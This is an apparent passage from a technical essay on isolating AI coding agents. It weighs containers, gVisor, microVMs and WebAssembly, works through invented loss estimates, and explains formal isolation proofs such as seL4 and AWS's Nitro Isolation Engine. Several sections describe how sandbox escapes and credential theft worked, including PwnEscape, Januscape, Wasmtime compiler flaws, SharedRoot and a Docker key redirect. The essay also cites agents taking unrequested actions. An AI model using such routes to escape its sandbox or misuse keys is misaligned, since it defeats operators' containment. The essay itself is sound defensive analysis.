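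Docker introduced the flaw in version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, and fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. The new version enforces the approved destinations, according to PCQuest. Thirteen built-in integrations used the faulty code, including those for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated the theft only for Anthropic, using a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. The Hacker News knew of no attacks as of 1 December.

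The damage would have depended on the key. Docker shares stored keys among all the sandboxes on a machine by default, so one malicious kit could expose a key that many projects used. According to Kennedy, a typical developer's GitHub token allows changes to that developer's repositories.

Severity scores for this flaw vary. Kennedy gives it 8.2 out of 10 under the older scoring system and 6.9 under the newer one, while Docker gives it 5.6 under the newer system. Docker's score is lower because it leaves out harm to the account behind the stolen key. Most of the potential damage is to that account, so an operator who ranked flaws by Docker's score would underestimate this one.

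Keeping keys in a proxy outside the container is better than putting them inside, where a compromised agent could read them, but it adds the proxy and its settings to the trusted computing base. Even a working proxy doesn't limit what the agent does with the key at an approved service. If the key allows deleting a repository, the agent can delete it through the proxy without ever seeing the key.

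### An illustrative calculation

The value of a container also depends on how often agents become compromised and how often they then escape. No reliable figures exist for either, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a year and 0.1% of them are compromised, giving 10 compromises. Each costs $5,000 inside the container and a further $2 million if the agent reaches the host. The expected loss for the year is then:

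expected loss = 10 × ($5,000 + chance of escape × $2 million)

The expected loss without a container is $20.05 million a year, assuming that every compromised agent reaches the host. With a container that 5% of compromised agents escape, it is $1.05 million. On these figures, the container saves $19 million a year, which is surely far more than it costs to run.

But no actual year costs $1.05 million. If the ten compromises are independent, the company has no escape in about 60% of years and loses $50,000. In just under a third of years it has one escape and loses $2.05 million, and in the rest it loses at least $4.05 million. The chance of at least one escape is about 40% in one year and over 99% in ten. The container makes escapes rarer but doesn't reduce the loss from each one.

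The assumption of independence may also be wrong, because the company's containers probably share the same kernel version and settings. In SandboxEscapeBench, success depended almost entirely on which weakness was present. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the company's servers have a weakness every compromised agent can use to escape, and that otherwise none can escape. The expected loss is still $1.05 million. But in 19 years out of 20 the company loses only $50,000, and in the remaining year all ten agents escape and it loses $20.05 million. A company that could survive one escape but not ten therefore needs to know whether escapes are independent, and it can't learn this from the expected loss, which is the same either way.

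The result also depends on the assumed loss of $5,000 per compromise inside the container, which may be far too low for an agent with a powerful token. If each such compromise costs $500,000, the expected loss with the container rises to $6 million, of which $5 million occurs without an escape. The company would then gain more from narrowing the token's permissions than from strengthening the boundary. The 0.1% compromise rate is uncertain too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Few of those actions would count as compromises, but they suggest that agents depart from their assigned tasks much more often than they are attacked.

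### Unpatched weeks and shared causes

A 5% average can hide short periods of much higher risk. Suppose the chance of escape is 2% in 50 weeks of the year and 80% in the other two, when an exploit is public and the company hasn't installed a fix. The average is (50 × 2% + 2 × 80%) ÷ 52, or 5%. If compromises are spread evenly over the year, those two weeks account for 62% of the escape risk. Stopping its agents for those two weeks would reduce the company's expected loss from $1.05 million to about $430,000.

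Attackers have a reason to concentrate on the same two weeks. If half of the ten compromises happened then, the company could expect about four escapes instead of one every two years, and its expected loss would be $8.25 million. Two weeks may also be optimistic, judging by Ubuntu's delay in fixing CVE-2026-80521.

Adding a second layer of isolation reduces the risk less when a shared cause can defeat both layers. If an agent has to defeat two layers, and each fails 5% of the time independently of the other, both fail in 0.25% of cases. If a shared cause defeats both layers 1% of the time, and they fail independently at 5% in the remaining cases, both fail in 1% + 99% × 0.25%, or about 1.25%, of cases, which is five times as many.

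| | Chance that a compromised agent reaches the host | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one escape in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5% | $1.05 million | 40% |
| Two independent layers | 0.25% | $100,000 | 2.5% |
| Two layers with a shared cause | 1.25% | $300,000 | 12% |

The second layer is still well worth having, but the shared cause now accounts for about 80% of the remaining risk. If the company improved one layer to a 2.5% failure rate, the chance of both layers failing would fall slightly, to about 1.12%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.75%.

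In the systems described so far, a single failure can often defeat several protections. One kernel enforces all of a container's restrictions, and a single runc flaw could disable AppArmor or SELinux. Kennedy found that a malicious kit update in Docker Sandboxes could redirect a key and also add the attacker's server to the network allowlist, again without a prompt. The approved list of key destinations and the network allowlist are therefore not independent protections against a stolen key.

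## Stronger boundaries that also lack a full proof

Operators can put another layer between the agent and the host kernel so that they don't rely on a single kernel to enforce every restriction. gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the agent's system calls. A microVM gives each sandbox its own Linux kernel on virtual hardware. A WebAssembly runtime accepts only programs in a format that has no system calls. All three expose less of the host to the agent, but none has a formal proof covering everything it relies on. In 2026, researchers found ways out of virtual machines and WebAssembly sandboxes.

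### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

When a program in a gVisor sandbox makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles it in its own kernel. Google's developers wrote that kernel in Go, a language that prevents most memory-safety errors. It runs in user space, the processor's unprivileged mode, so it still relies on the host's kernel for some operations, such as reading data from a disk. It needs far fewer of the host's system calls than ordinary software does, and a seccomp filter blocks the rest.

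If the example team switched to gVisor, its agent's tests would open files through gVisor's code. An attempt to exploit CVE-2026-80521, the flaw in how Linux cleans up AF_UNIX sockets, would normally reach gVisor's implementation of those sockets, which doesn't share Linux's code. To take over the host, an attacker would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the host kernel that gVisor still uses.

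Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three AI agents in gVisor sandboxes, along with the agents' models, chat server and web browsers. They let one agent's container run as root, because root in a gVisor sandbox does not have root privileges on the host. They also ran a Docker daemon inside gVisor so that another agent could build and start containers. The example team could do the same instead of mounting the server's own Docker socket, and gVisor would then confine the daemon's root privileges to the sandbox. The article, published on the gVisor project's website, shows that this software can run in gVisor, but nobody tested the setup by attacking it.

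Some of the options in that demonstration widen the interface again. To connect the agent to its Docker daemon, Perot and Chen enabled access to AF_UNIX sockets outside the sandbox. They also let sandboxed programs use NVIDIA graphics processors, which requires gVisor to pass requests to the host's driver. Their instructions install version 1.19.0 of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a privileged program that runs outside the sandbox. CVE-2026-24260 affects that version, though their setup may not have been exploitable. The trusted computing base therefore includes gVisor, the host calls it makes, any drivers it exposes and the tools that start it.

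Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, mainly to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. It runs these sandboxes on isolated infrastructure and gives each session a temporary file system, so it doesn't depend on gVisor alone. A coding agent that needs a persistent workspace can't have all of these protections.

### MicroVMs: a separate kernel on virtual hardware

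In a microVM, the agent's system calls go to a guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep that kernel out of the host's memory. On a Linux host, KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine), a part of the host kernel, manages this. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, provides the guest's virtual disk, network card and other devices. KVM and the monitor together act as the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a small monitor with few devices. Kata Containers lets Kubernetes start microVMs in much the same way as containers.

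The guest kernel is therefore normally outside the trusted computing base, which still includes KVM, the monitor, the processor, the settings, and the host code that carries the guest's network and disk traffic. Firecracker also comes with a companion program, the jailer, which confines the monitor with ordinary Linux restrictions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone escapes from the microVM.

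In July 2026, Red Hat published a comparison of two protections against Copy Fail, the page-cache flaw. Eitan Geiger ran the same coding agent in three pods. The first used a Kata microVM. The second was an ordinary container with OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that restricts an agent's file access, system calls and network traffic. The third combined the two. In each pod, he tried to use the flaw to alter a harmless file from the container's image. He then started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether the file had changed there.

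After the test in the ordinary container, the altered file appeared in the new container, even though all of OpenShell's protections were on. Rickerd didn't describe trying this direct route in his earlier test for the same company. The file stayed intact in both microVM pods. Kata delivers files to the guest without exposing the host's page cache, so the exploit couldn't write to it.

Geiger labels the first result "host compromised", which overstates what his test showed. He altered another container's file, which is an escape, but he didn't run code on the host. Docker's current default filter blocks the cryptographic sockets that Copy Fail needs, so a container with that filter might also have stopped the exploit. Red Hat also sells the microVM product he tested. Still, the result supports the main argument for a separate kernel, since the separate kernel stopped an exploit that several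 application-level protections had not.

In the same set of tests, the microVM did not stop a data leak. Geiger sent the agent's environment variables, which included API keys, to a test server elsewhere on the network. The request succeeded from the pod with only a microVM, while OpenShell's proxy blocked it in the other two pods. He ran the request himself instead of tricking the agent into it, so this tested the network rules, not the model.

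### WebAssembly: programs without system calls

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format first developed for web browsers. A program in this format, called a module, can use only its own memory and the functions its host gives it, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). Its code can jump only to checked locations. If the example team gave a module only a function for reading files in the repository, the module could not open a network connection.

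A runtime such as Wasmtime compiles a module into machine code that keeps the module within these limits. The trusted computing base includes the compiler, the rest of the runtime, every function the host provides, and the operating system underneath. Compiler errors are especially dangerous because a module often runs in the same process as the runtime, with no hardware boundary between them. If the compiler produces the wrong instructions, the module may reach memory outside its sandbox.

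Wasmtime's maintainers disclosed two such flaws on 19 October 2026, both in its default compiler, Cranelift. CVE-2026-115889 affected all processor types and CVE-2026-115893 only ARM64. The maintainers rated each 9.9 out of 10 for severity and reported no attacks. ARM64 servers patched against an earlier Cranelift escape in April were still vulnerable to the second flaw. Discontinued versions got no fix, including a long-term version whose support had ended in August.

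An attacker can use either flaw only if a vulnerable version of Wasmtime compiles a module they control. The Hacker News considers the risk highest for services that compile other people's modules. A sandbox for code written by an AI agent is one of these services, because a compromised agent chooses what goes into the module. The operator can run Wasmtime inside a container or microVM, so a module that escapes the runtime is still contained by another boundary.

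WebAssembly is a poor fit for a whole coding agent. The agent needs a command line, compilers and package managers, and most of those expect an ordinary operating system. Developers would have to rebuild each tool for WebAssembly and supply the functions it needs, and each function gives the agent more to attack. WebAssembly is probably more useful for small, self-contained tasks. Only one of the 22 sandboxes in Prasakis's comparison uses it, while 12 use virtual machines, but he was looking for microVM products, so these numbers don't represent the whole market.

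### What the extra layer costs

The three designs add overhead in different places. gVisor adds work to system calls, so it slows a program that opens thousands of files more than one that mostly does arithmetic. A microVM has to start a kernel and set aside memory for it, but after that most of the guest's instructions run directly on the processor. A WebAssembly runtime has to compile each module, and the resulting code may run more slowly than a normal program.

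| | What the agent's code meets first | What else must work correctly | Where the cost mainly falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The container runtime and settings | Very little extra |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | The host calls gVisor makes and any exposed drivers | System calls and file access |
| MicroVM | The guest kernel | KVM, the monitor, and the host's network and disk code | Start-up and memory |
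| WebAssembly | The compiler and runtime | The functions the host provides and the host's kernel | Compilation, running speed and rebuilding software |

How much the slowdown matters depends on how the team uses its agent. Suppose a microVM takes one second longer to start than a container. That adds one second to an hour-long session, but almost 17 minutes of machine time if the team starts a new microVM for each of 1,000 tests. Similarly, if gVisor added 20 microseconds each time a program opened a file, a build that opens a million files would take 20 seconds longer. These numbers are invented, so the team would have to measure its own workload.

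The agent also spends much of its time waiting for the model. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* says that the overhead of full virtualisation is usually modest compared with the cost of the model calls, and recommends it for agents. Anthropic's documentation notes that isolation technologies also differ in operational complexity. A small team may notice the added complexity more than the slower start, because it must update another kernel and work out how to share files with each virtual machine.

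### PwnEscape and the host's network code

Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code in containers inside Firecracker microVMs. Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* explains that Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where code in the virtual machine can't tamper with it. In August 2026, Vercel invited researchers to break out of the sandbox. It said "we need to see the boundary break," so it wouldn't pay for flaws found only by analysing code.

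Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) during this challenge and received $50,000, the maximum for one report. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which processes every packet a guest sends. Vercel's chief executive had first announced it as a flaw in KVM, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* traces the faulty code to a 2008 version of Linux.

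A virtual machine often leaves the host to finish computing a packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors, and tells the host where in the packet to write it. The host's kernel didn't check that this position was outside the packet's header, so a virtual machine could make the kernel overwrite part of a header it had already checked. The kernel then relied on the altered header and could read or write memory beyond the packet.

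The consequences were much smaller in Vercel's live service than in the laboratory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed a repeatable leak of about 32 bytes of host memory per packet from its production sandboxes. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading customers' files, secrets or application data. The hosts that Yibelo crashed and ran code on were his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. He stressed that he wasn't claiming to have run commands as root in any company's production environment.

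To demonstrate running code on the host, Yibelo also ran Firecracker directly as root, without its jailer. iTnews points out that production systems aren't meant to run this way, and that the jailer limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker. It's hard to know how much the jailer would have helped here. The host's kernel enforces its restrictions, and the exploit could read and write the host's memory, so an attacker might be able to remove them, although nobody has published such an attack.

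AWS said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services weren't affected, though Vercel's sandboxes run on servers rented through EC2. Those are bare-metal servers, on which the customer runs the host operating system, so Vercel was presumably responsible for keeping the host's kernel safe. Lambda also uses Firecracker, which suggests that an operator can't tell much about exposure to this flaw from the choice of monitor and would need to know how the host handles guest traffic.

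PwnEscape also weakens a common argument for microVMs. Prasakis argues that an attacker in a microVM cannot reach the host's kernel without first escaping the monitor. This is largely true of system calls, but any microVM with a network connection sends packets through some code on the host. A smaller interface removes many escape paths, but those that remain can still lead into the host's kernel.

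Vercel's container, microVM and firewall could each stop some attacks that the others missed, but all three depended on the host's kernel, which had to process the guest's traffic. Moving the firewall into the guest wouldn't solve the problem, because the guest's packets would still pass through the host. A host flaw like this one is the shared cause in the earlier two-layer calculation, and adding a third layer on the same host wouldn't remove it.

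Nobody has reported attacks using PwnEscape. The kernel's developers accepted a fix on 8 October and added it to mainline Linux on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on their updates at the end of October. Operators have to patch the host and restart it, because no change inside a guest helps. The fix is only partial. The fix's author calls it a defence-in-depth measure, and the developers still plan a fuller check of packets as they enter the kernel.

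### Flaws in the hypervisor itself

Other flaws of 2026 were in the virtualisation software. Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a use-after-free bug, had been in KVM since 2010. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* quotes a security specialist who says that most standard deployments never run the faulty code. Nested virtualisation, in which one virtual machine runs inside another, causes that code to run again.

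The attacker also needs root inside the guest. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, suggests combining it with another flaw, such as Dirty Frag, to get root, according to Security.NL's *Nieuw Linux-lek laat aanvaller uit guest VM ontsnappen en host overnemen*. Kim says Januscape is the first KVM escape that works on both Intel and AMD processors. He published a demonstration that crashes the host but withheld the exploit that takes it over. Google awarded him $250,000 through a programme for KVM escapes.

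If the example team's agent doesn't need to start its own virtual machines, turning off nested virtualisation removes this route. That would have been sensible even before Januscape was known, just as a server shouldn't load kernel modules it doesn't use. A team whose agent tests virtual machine software can't do this so easily, so the older KVM code is part of its boundary.

AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), disclosed in April, describes an error in one of Firecracker's virtual device interfaces that let a guest's root user write outside the intended memory. The user could crash Firecracker or potentially run code on the host. Three months earlier, AWS had disclosed that the jailer, the program that sets up Firecracker's restrictions, could follow a symbolic link and overwrite files on the host. Several flaws in runc, which sets up the restrictions on containers, involved the same kind of mistake.

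A small monitor should have fewer such errors than the full Linux kernel, because it has much less code and offers far fewer operations. The number of published flaws can't confirm this by itself, since researchers examine the two very differently. The Firecracker flaw has a clearer entry point than most kernel flaws, so an operator can more easily tell whether a particular sandbox was exposed.

### A shared file system in Claude Cowork

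An operator can also remove most of a virtual machine's protection through its settings. Claude Cowork's virtual machine is supposed to give the agent access only to the folders the user connects. But researchers at the security company Accomplish AI found that on Macs, the application shared the computer's entire file system with the virtual machine, with read and write access, though only the guest's root user could see it. The Hacker News reports that they named the flaw SharedRoot.

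The agent ran as an ordinary user, so the researchers first used a known flaw in the guest's kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to give it root access in the guest. The agent could then read and change any file that the logged-in user could, including keys and cloud credentials, and the user saw no permission prompt. The attack did not require breaking the hypervisor.

The guest's kernel would normally have been outside the trusted computing base, but sharing the whole file system made it part of that base. Files on the Mac were protected about as well as they would be by a container, because one kernel flaw was enough to reach them. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that faster patching won't solve this, because there is probably always another flaw of the same type.

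Anthropic closed the report as informative and didn't issue a fix. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but people who run it on their own computers are still exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw had affected about 500,000 macOS users with local sessions, which counts everyone who could have been at risk rather than those who lost files.

Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders that the user has connected, or at least making the wider share read-only. Sharing only the connected folders is much safer, since an attacker who can read every file can still steal credentials. It also recommends restricting the kernel features that the researchers used to become root. This would make an attack harder, but narrowing the share limits what a successful attack can reach, so it would still help against an undiscovered kernel flaw.

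### Sharing a processor

Even if the software has no bugs, programs on the same machine can leak information to each other through the processor. Processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need it. They discard the results they don't need, but some traces remain in the caches, where the processor keeps recently used data. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attacks that infer secrets from the timing differences these traces cause. Such leaks are called side channels because the information doesn't pass through the normal interface.

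gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly all leave some of the processor shared. Updates to processors and kernels block many known attacks, some at a cost in speed. Operators can also keep different customers' programs from running on the same processor core at the same time. WebAssembly makes the problem harder if a module shares a process with secrets, because the processor's usual memory protection doesn't separate them. For the example team, the safest arrangement would be to run the agent on a machine that holds nobody else's data.

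According to DIGIT, guidance on agents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre proposes levels of compute isolation, ranging from no separation between an agent and other workloads to dedicated hardware at the highest level. The guidance has a similar scale for networks, which ends with no outside access and a model that runs locally.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with access only to what the task requires. The NCSC also advises organisations to separate the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, and warns that an agent might discover weaknesses in the controls around it. If the example team followed this advice and gave its agent a separate server, an escape through PwnEscape or Januscape would no longer expose the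 other teams' files directly. The agent could still misuse its token, and an attacker with root on that server could try to reach other machines over the network.

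## What a formal proof of isolation establishes

Developers and researchers have reviewed, tested and attacked the code behind containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly, and they keep finding flaws. No amount of this work can show that none remain. A formal proof of isolation can rule out whole kinds of flaw, but only in the code it covers and only if its assumptions are true. Its value to the example team would depend on exactly what it proves.

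### The reference monitor

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report on the problem, concluded that the main unsolved threat was the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the operating system. Until then, the military had mostly put a barrier around each computer and cleared everybody inside it to the highest level, which doesn't help against an attacker who is allowed inside. A coding agent poses the same problem because running programs is its job.

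The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access. In the example agent's row, the repository's column would contain "read" and "write", and the columns for the other teams' files would be empty.

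Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the mechanism is too big to analyze and test completely, nobody can know whether it is tamper-proof and always invoked. Anderson shows this with GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware acted as a simple reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own memory. But a program that needed to read from a disk had to call the operating system, which did the work with that check switched off, so the system didn't always invoke the monitor. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would make the monitor far too big, since the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The monitor wouldn't be tamper-proof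 either, because several teams had broken into the operating system.

A Linux container has much the same structure because the kernel code that carries out a permitted system call isn't confined either. The monitor is therefore the whole running kernel, which is many times larger than GCOS III.

Anderson saw little chance of securing such a system afterwards. The panel recommended collecting all the security functions in one small "security kernel" and designing the rest around it. One of its two suggested designs was a control program that gives each user a separate virtual machine. The reference monitor didn't cover checking who a user is, guarding the building or protecting communication lines, and the panel assumed that the hardware worked properly.

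### A definition of isolation

A program can learn a secret without accessing the file that holds it, as Lampson showed with covert channels. Checking each access is therefore not enough. A proof of confidentiality needs a property that covers every way information can flow, usually noninterference.

Take a system with two processes, the agent A and another team's program B. A state of the system records everything that the model includes, such as the contents of memory. Write s ≈ t if everything A can see is the same in state s as in state t, so that A can't tell them apart. B does not interfere with A if two conditions hold:

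1. Whenever s ≈ t and A takes the same step from both, the resulting states s′ and t′ satisfy s′ ≈ t′.
2. Whenever B takes a step from any state s, the resulting state s′ satisfies s′ ≈ s.

The first condition means that what A sees after its own step depends only on what it could see before. The second means that B's steps don't change A's view. Applying the conditions one step at a time shows that, however long the system runs, A sees the same thing whatever data B holds and whether or not B runs.

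Suppose processes A and B store files on the same 10 GB disk. A can see its own disk usage and whether its requests for more space succeed, but not B's usage. The table shows what happens when A requests one more gigabyte under two rules, each with two starting states that look the same to A.

| Rule | Used before (A, B) | Used after A's request (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas of 5 GB each | 3 GB, 1 GB | 4 GB, 1 GB |
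| Fixed quotas of 5 GB each | 3 GB, 5 GB | 4 GB, 5 GB |
| One shared pool of 10 GB | 3 GB, 1 GB | 4 GB, 1 GB |
| One shared pool of 10 GB | 3 GB, 7 GB | 3 GB, 7 GB (request refused) |

With fixed quotas, the two states still look the same to A afterwards. This is true of every such pair because the rule for A's request never uses B's number. B's requests change only B's number, so the second condition holds too, and B does not interfere with A.

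With the shared pool, A's request for a gigabyte succeeds in one case and fails in the other. The first condition therefore fails, and one counterexample is enough to disprove noninterference. A learns that B is using the rest of the disk, although A never opened B's files and the system enforced every file permission. B could leak a secret to A one bit at a time by filling and emptying the disk.

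Swapping A and B turns this into a test for integrity. If A does not interfere with B, the agent can't alter the other team's data or affect its program in any other way. The shared pool also fails this test, because the agent could fill the disk and stop the other team from saving its work.

Noninterference is too strict for most real systems, which have to let some information through. The example agent, for instance, must be able to push code. A proof can allow for this by listing the permitted flows and showing that there are no others, but how much protection this gives depends on which flows are listed.

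### How a proof differs from a test or an audit

A tester would try the quota rule on some pairs of numbers, but the argument above covers every pair because it depends on the form of the rule. Even a small function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Real proofs are too long and tedious for people to check reliably, so researchers use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the laws of logic. The checker should reject a false step even if the proof's author was careless or dishonest. People only have to trust the checker, the assumptions and the specification, which is the formal statement of what the system should do.

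Audits and attacks depend much more on who carries them out. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups the military hired to break into its own systems. A team that succeeds reveals a flaw, but if it fails, "the security state of the system is unknown". Bug bounties have the same limit. Vercel's challenge uncovered PwnEscape, whose faulty code dated from 2008. If nobody had entered, Vercel would have had a clean result despite the flaw.

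A test runs the real system on a real processor, so it may also reveal that one of a proof's assumptions is false, which the proof itself can't do. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS's announcement of its proved isolation software, describes verification and testing as complementary because testing covers the parts AWS hasn't verified yet.

The seL4 project cites an experiment on CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Researchers used the tool Csmith to generate test programs and looked for cases where a compiler produced wrong code. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested, but as of early 2011 they had found none in CompCert's development version after about six years of processor time. The result suggests that a proof of this kind removes real bugs as well as theoretical ones, although a compiler isn't an isolation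 boundary.

### seL4 and SeKVM

The best-known proof about an operating system covers seL4, a microkernel, which provides only basic services such as memory management and message passing and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs outside it. *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and assembly code are correct.

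According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel originally had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, or almost 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including kernel design, new tools and much new research, so a second kernel of the same size should take less.

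Proving that code matches its specification doesn't by itself prove isolation, because the specification might let one program read another's memory. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs that seL4 enforces access control correctly (integrity) and that information flows only where it should (confidentiality). Another proof shows that the kernel's binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code, so the kernel's users no longer have to trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

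To run its agent on seL4, the example team would need much more than the kernel. The agent's tools are built for Linux, so the team might run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The software that manages the virtual machine would then need its own proof or a design that keeps it from harming the other teams. The team would also have to decide which program gets access to what, and seL4 would enforce those decisions even if they were bad.

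SeKVM is closer to the software most servers run. Its developers moved the KVM code that protects each virtual machine's memory into a small core and proved that this core keeps the memory private even if the rest of KVM and Linux misbehaves. A flaw elsewhere in the host's kernel can still crash the machine, but it shouldn't expose one guest's memory to another. This approach gives some of the benefit of a proof without verifying Linux, and Amazon's much larger project uses the same idea.

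### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that isolates the virtual machines on a server from each other. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that the engine was part of AWS's newest servers, which use its Graviton5 processor. Saidi writes that it is available on all Graviton5 virtual machines and that customers don't need to turn it on.

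AWS's existing hypervisor was hard to verify because it also contained device drivers and business logic. The engineers therefore moved the part that enforces isolation into a separate engine, rewritten in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The rest of the hypervisor still controls when virtual machines are created and how much memory they get, but it no longer has direct access to customers' data. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting. This design closely resembles the 1972 panel's reference monitor, and it means that most of the hypervisor no longer has to be correct for customers' data to stay private.

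Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains how the proof works. The engineers first wrote a specification for each request the engine handles, stating what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, a virtual processor might send a request to turn itself on. It must already be on to send the request, so the engine should return an error and change nothing else. Even this trivial case needs a long specification, because it has to state everything that stays the same and every check the engine has already made.

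The engineers then proved that the code meets these specifications, always finishes and never accesses memory it shouldn't. They separately proved confidentiality and integrity for a simplified model of the engine and connected that model to the detailed specifications. The confidentiality proof uses a form of noninterference, and it implies that the engine always erases a virtual machine's memory before giving that memory to another. Cloudflare's container service had a similar problem with leftover data, though on disks instead of in memory.

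Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, describe its confidentiality result as keeping a virtual machine's state hidden except for permitted flows, which are the information the machine has to reveal to do its work. For integrity, they proved that operations on one virtual machine don't affect the private state of another.

According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the proof had about 260,000 lines in December 2025. It had grown to about 330,000 by the time AWS launched the servers. Mulligan also reports that the team used two other tools to prove the engine's locks correct. These locks keep processor cores from changing the same data at once. Simultaneous changes of this kind caused several recent container escapes.

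AWS calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, which is a broader claim than the proof supports. Chong and colleagues write that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but they list only some operations as covered by the proof. These include the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, and some handling of memory faults. The proof does not yet cover managing PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which signals a virtual machine when a device needs attention. Devices can often write to memory directly, so a mistake in managing them could break isolation without contradicting anything AWS has proved.

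The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Outsiders have had little chance to check the proof. AWS has published the general-purpose proof tools and a white paper, and Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security company NCC Group among AWS's independent validations, but that review examined the architecture of the older system, before the engine existed.

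If the example team's server were a virtual machine on Graviton5, the proof would cover the boundary between that server and AWS's other customers, but not the boundary between the agent's container and the other teams' containers, since they would all share a Linux kernel inside the same virtual machine. To put the proved code between the agent and those containers, the team would have to rent a separate virtual machine for the agent.

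### Why Linux containers have no such proof

Size is the most obvious obstacle. OpenAI's agents searched roughly 3 million lines of reachable kernel code, 400 times the amount of C that the original seL4 proof covered. As a rough guide, a proof of that code at seL4's rates would need 80 million lines and 10,000 person-years. Better tools would lower these figures, but the more numerous interactions between parts of a large kernel would raise them.

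Verifying only the reachable code might not be enough, because the rest of the kernel runs with the same privileges. Linux also changes too fast to keep a proof up to date. The code added for one recent version was more than 60 times the size of the C code in the seL4 proof, and every change to verified code requires checking the proof again and often repairing it.

A proof would also need a complete formal specification of what each system call should do, and Linux doesn't have one. Its manual pages describe the calls in ordinary English, and where the pages are vague, programmers rely on what the kernel does.

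But no amount of effort could prove noninterference for ordinary containers, because they don't have that property. They normally share disk space, as in the second rule of the example, as well as the system clock, the page cache and processor time. Anyone who wanted a proof would first have to find a weaker property that is true, such as "no container can read or change another's files", and list every flow it permits. They would also have to hold the settings constant, because the property would fail if an operator started a privileged container.

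Researchers could prove something narrower, such as that seccomp applies its list of permitted system calls correctly. Such a proof would be useful, but it would not have stopped the exploit for CVE-2026-80521, which used only permitted calls. The projects that have proved isolation all proved it for a small component they had designed or separated out for the purpose, as Anderson recommended.

### A proof about the agent's own software

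*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal proof to a different layer, the agent framework, which is the software that carries out the model's chosen actions. The paper describes a framework with a proof that it never carries out a forbidden action, whatever the model chooses.

The proof does not depend on the model's training, intentions or ability. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, Moon and Varshney represent the model as a procedure with no body, which may return any value of the type "action". The verifier must show that the framework behaves safely for every such value. Sandbox designers make the same pessimistic assumption about a compromised agent, that it may take any available action.

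Dafny first proves that a simple abstract model of the framework satisfies the safety policy for every possible sequence of actions. It then proves that the detailed model matches the abstract one. The two models start in matching states, and whenever the detailed model takes a step, the abstract model can take one with the same action that leaves the two in matching states again. If the abstract step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed one. By induction, every step the detailed model takes satisfies the policy.

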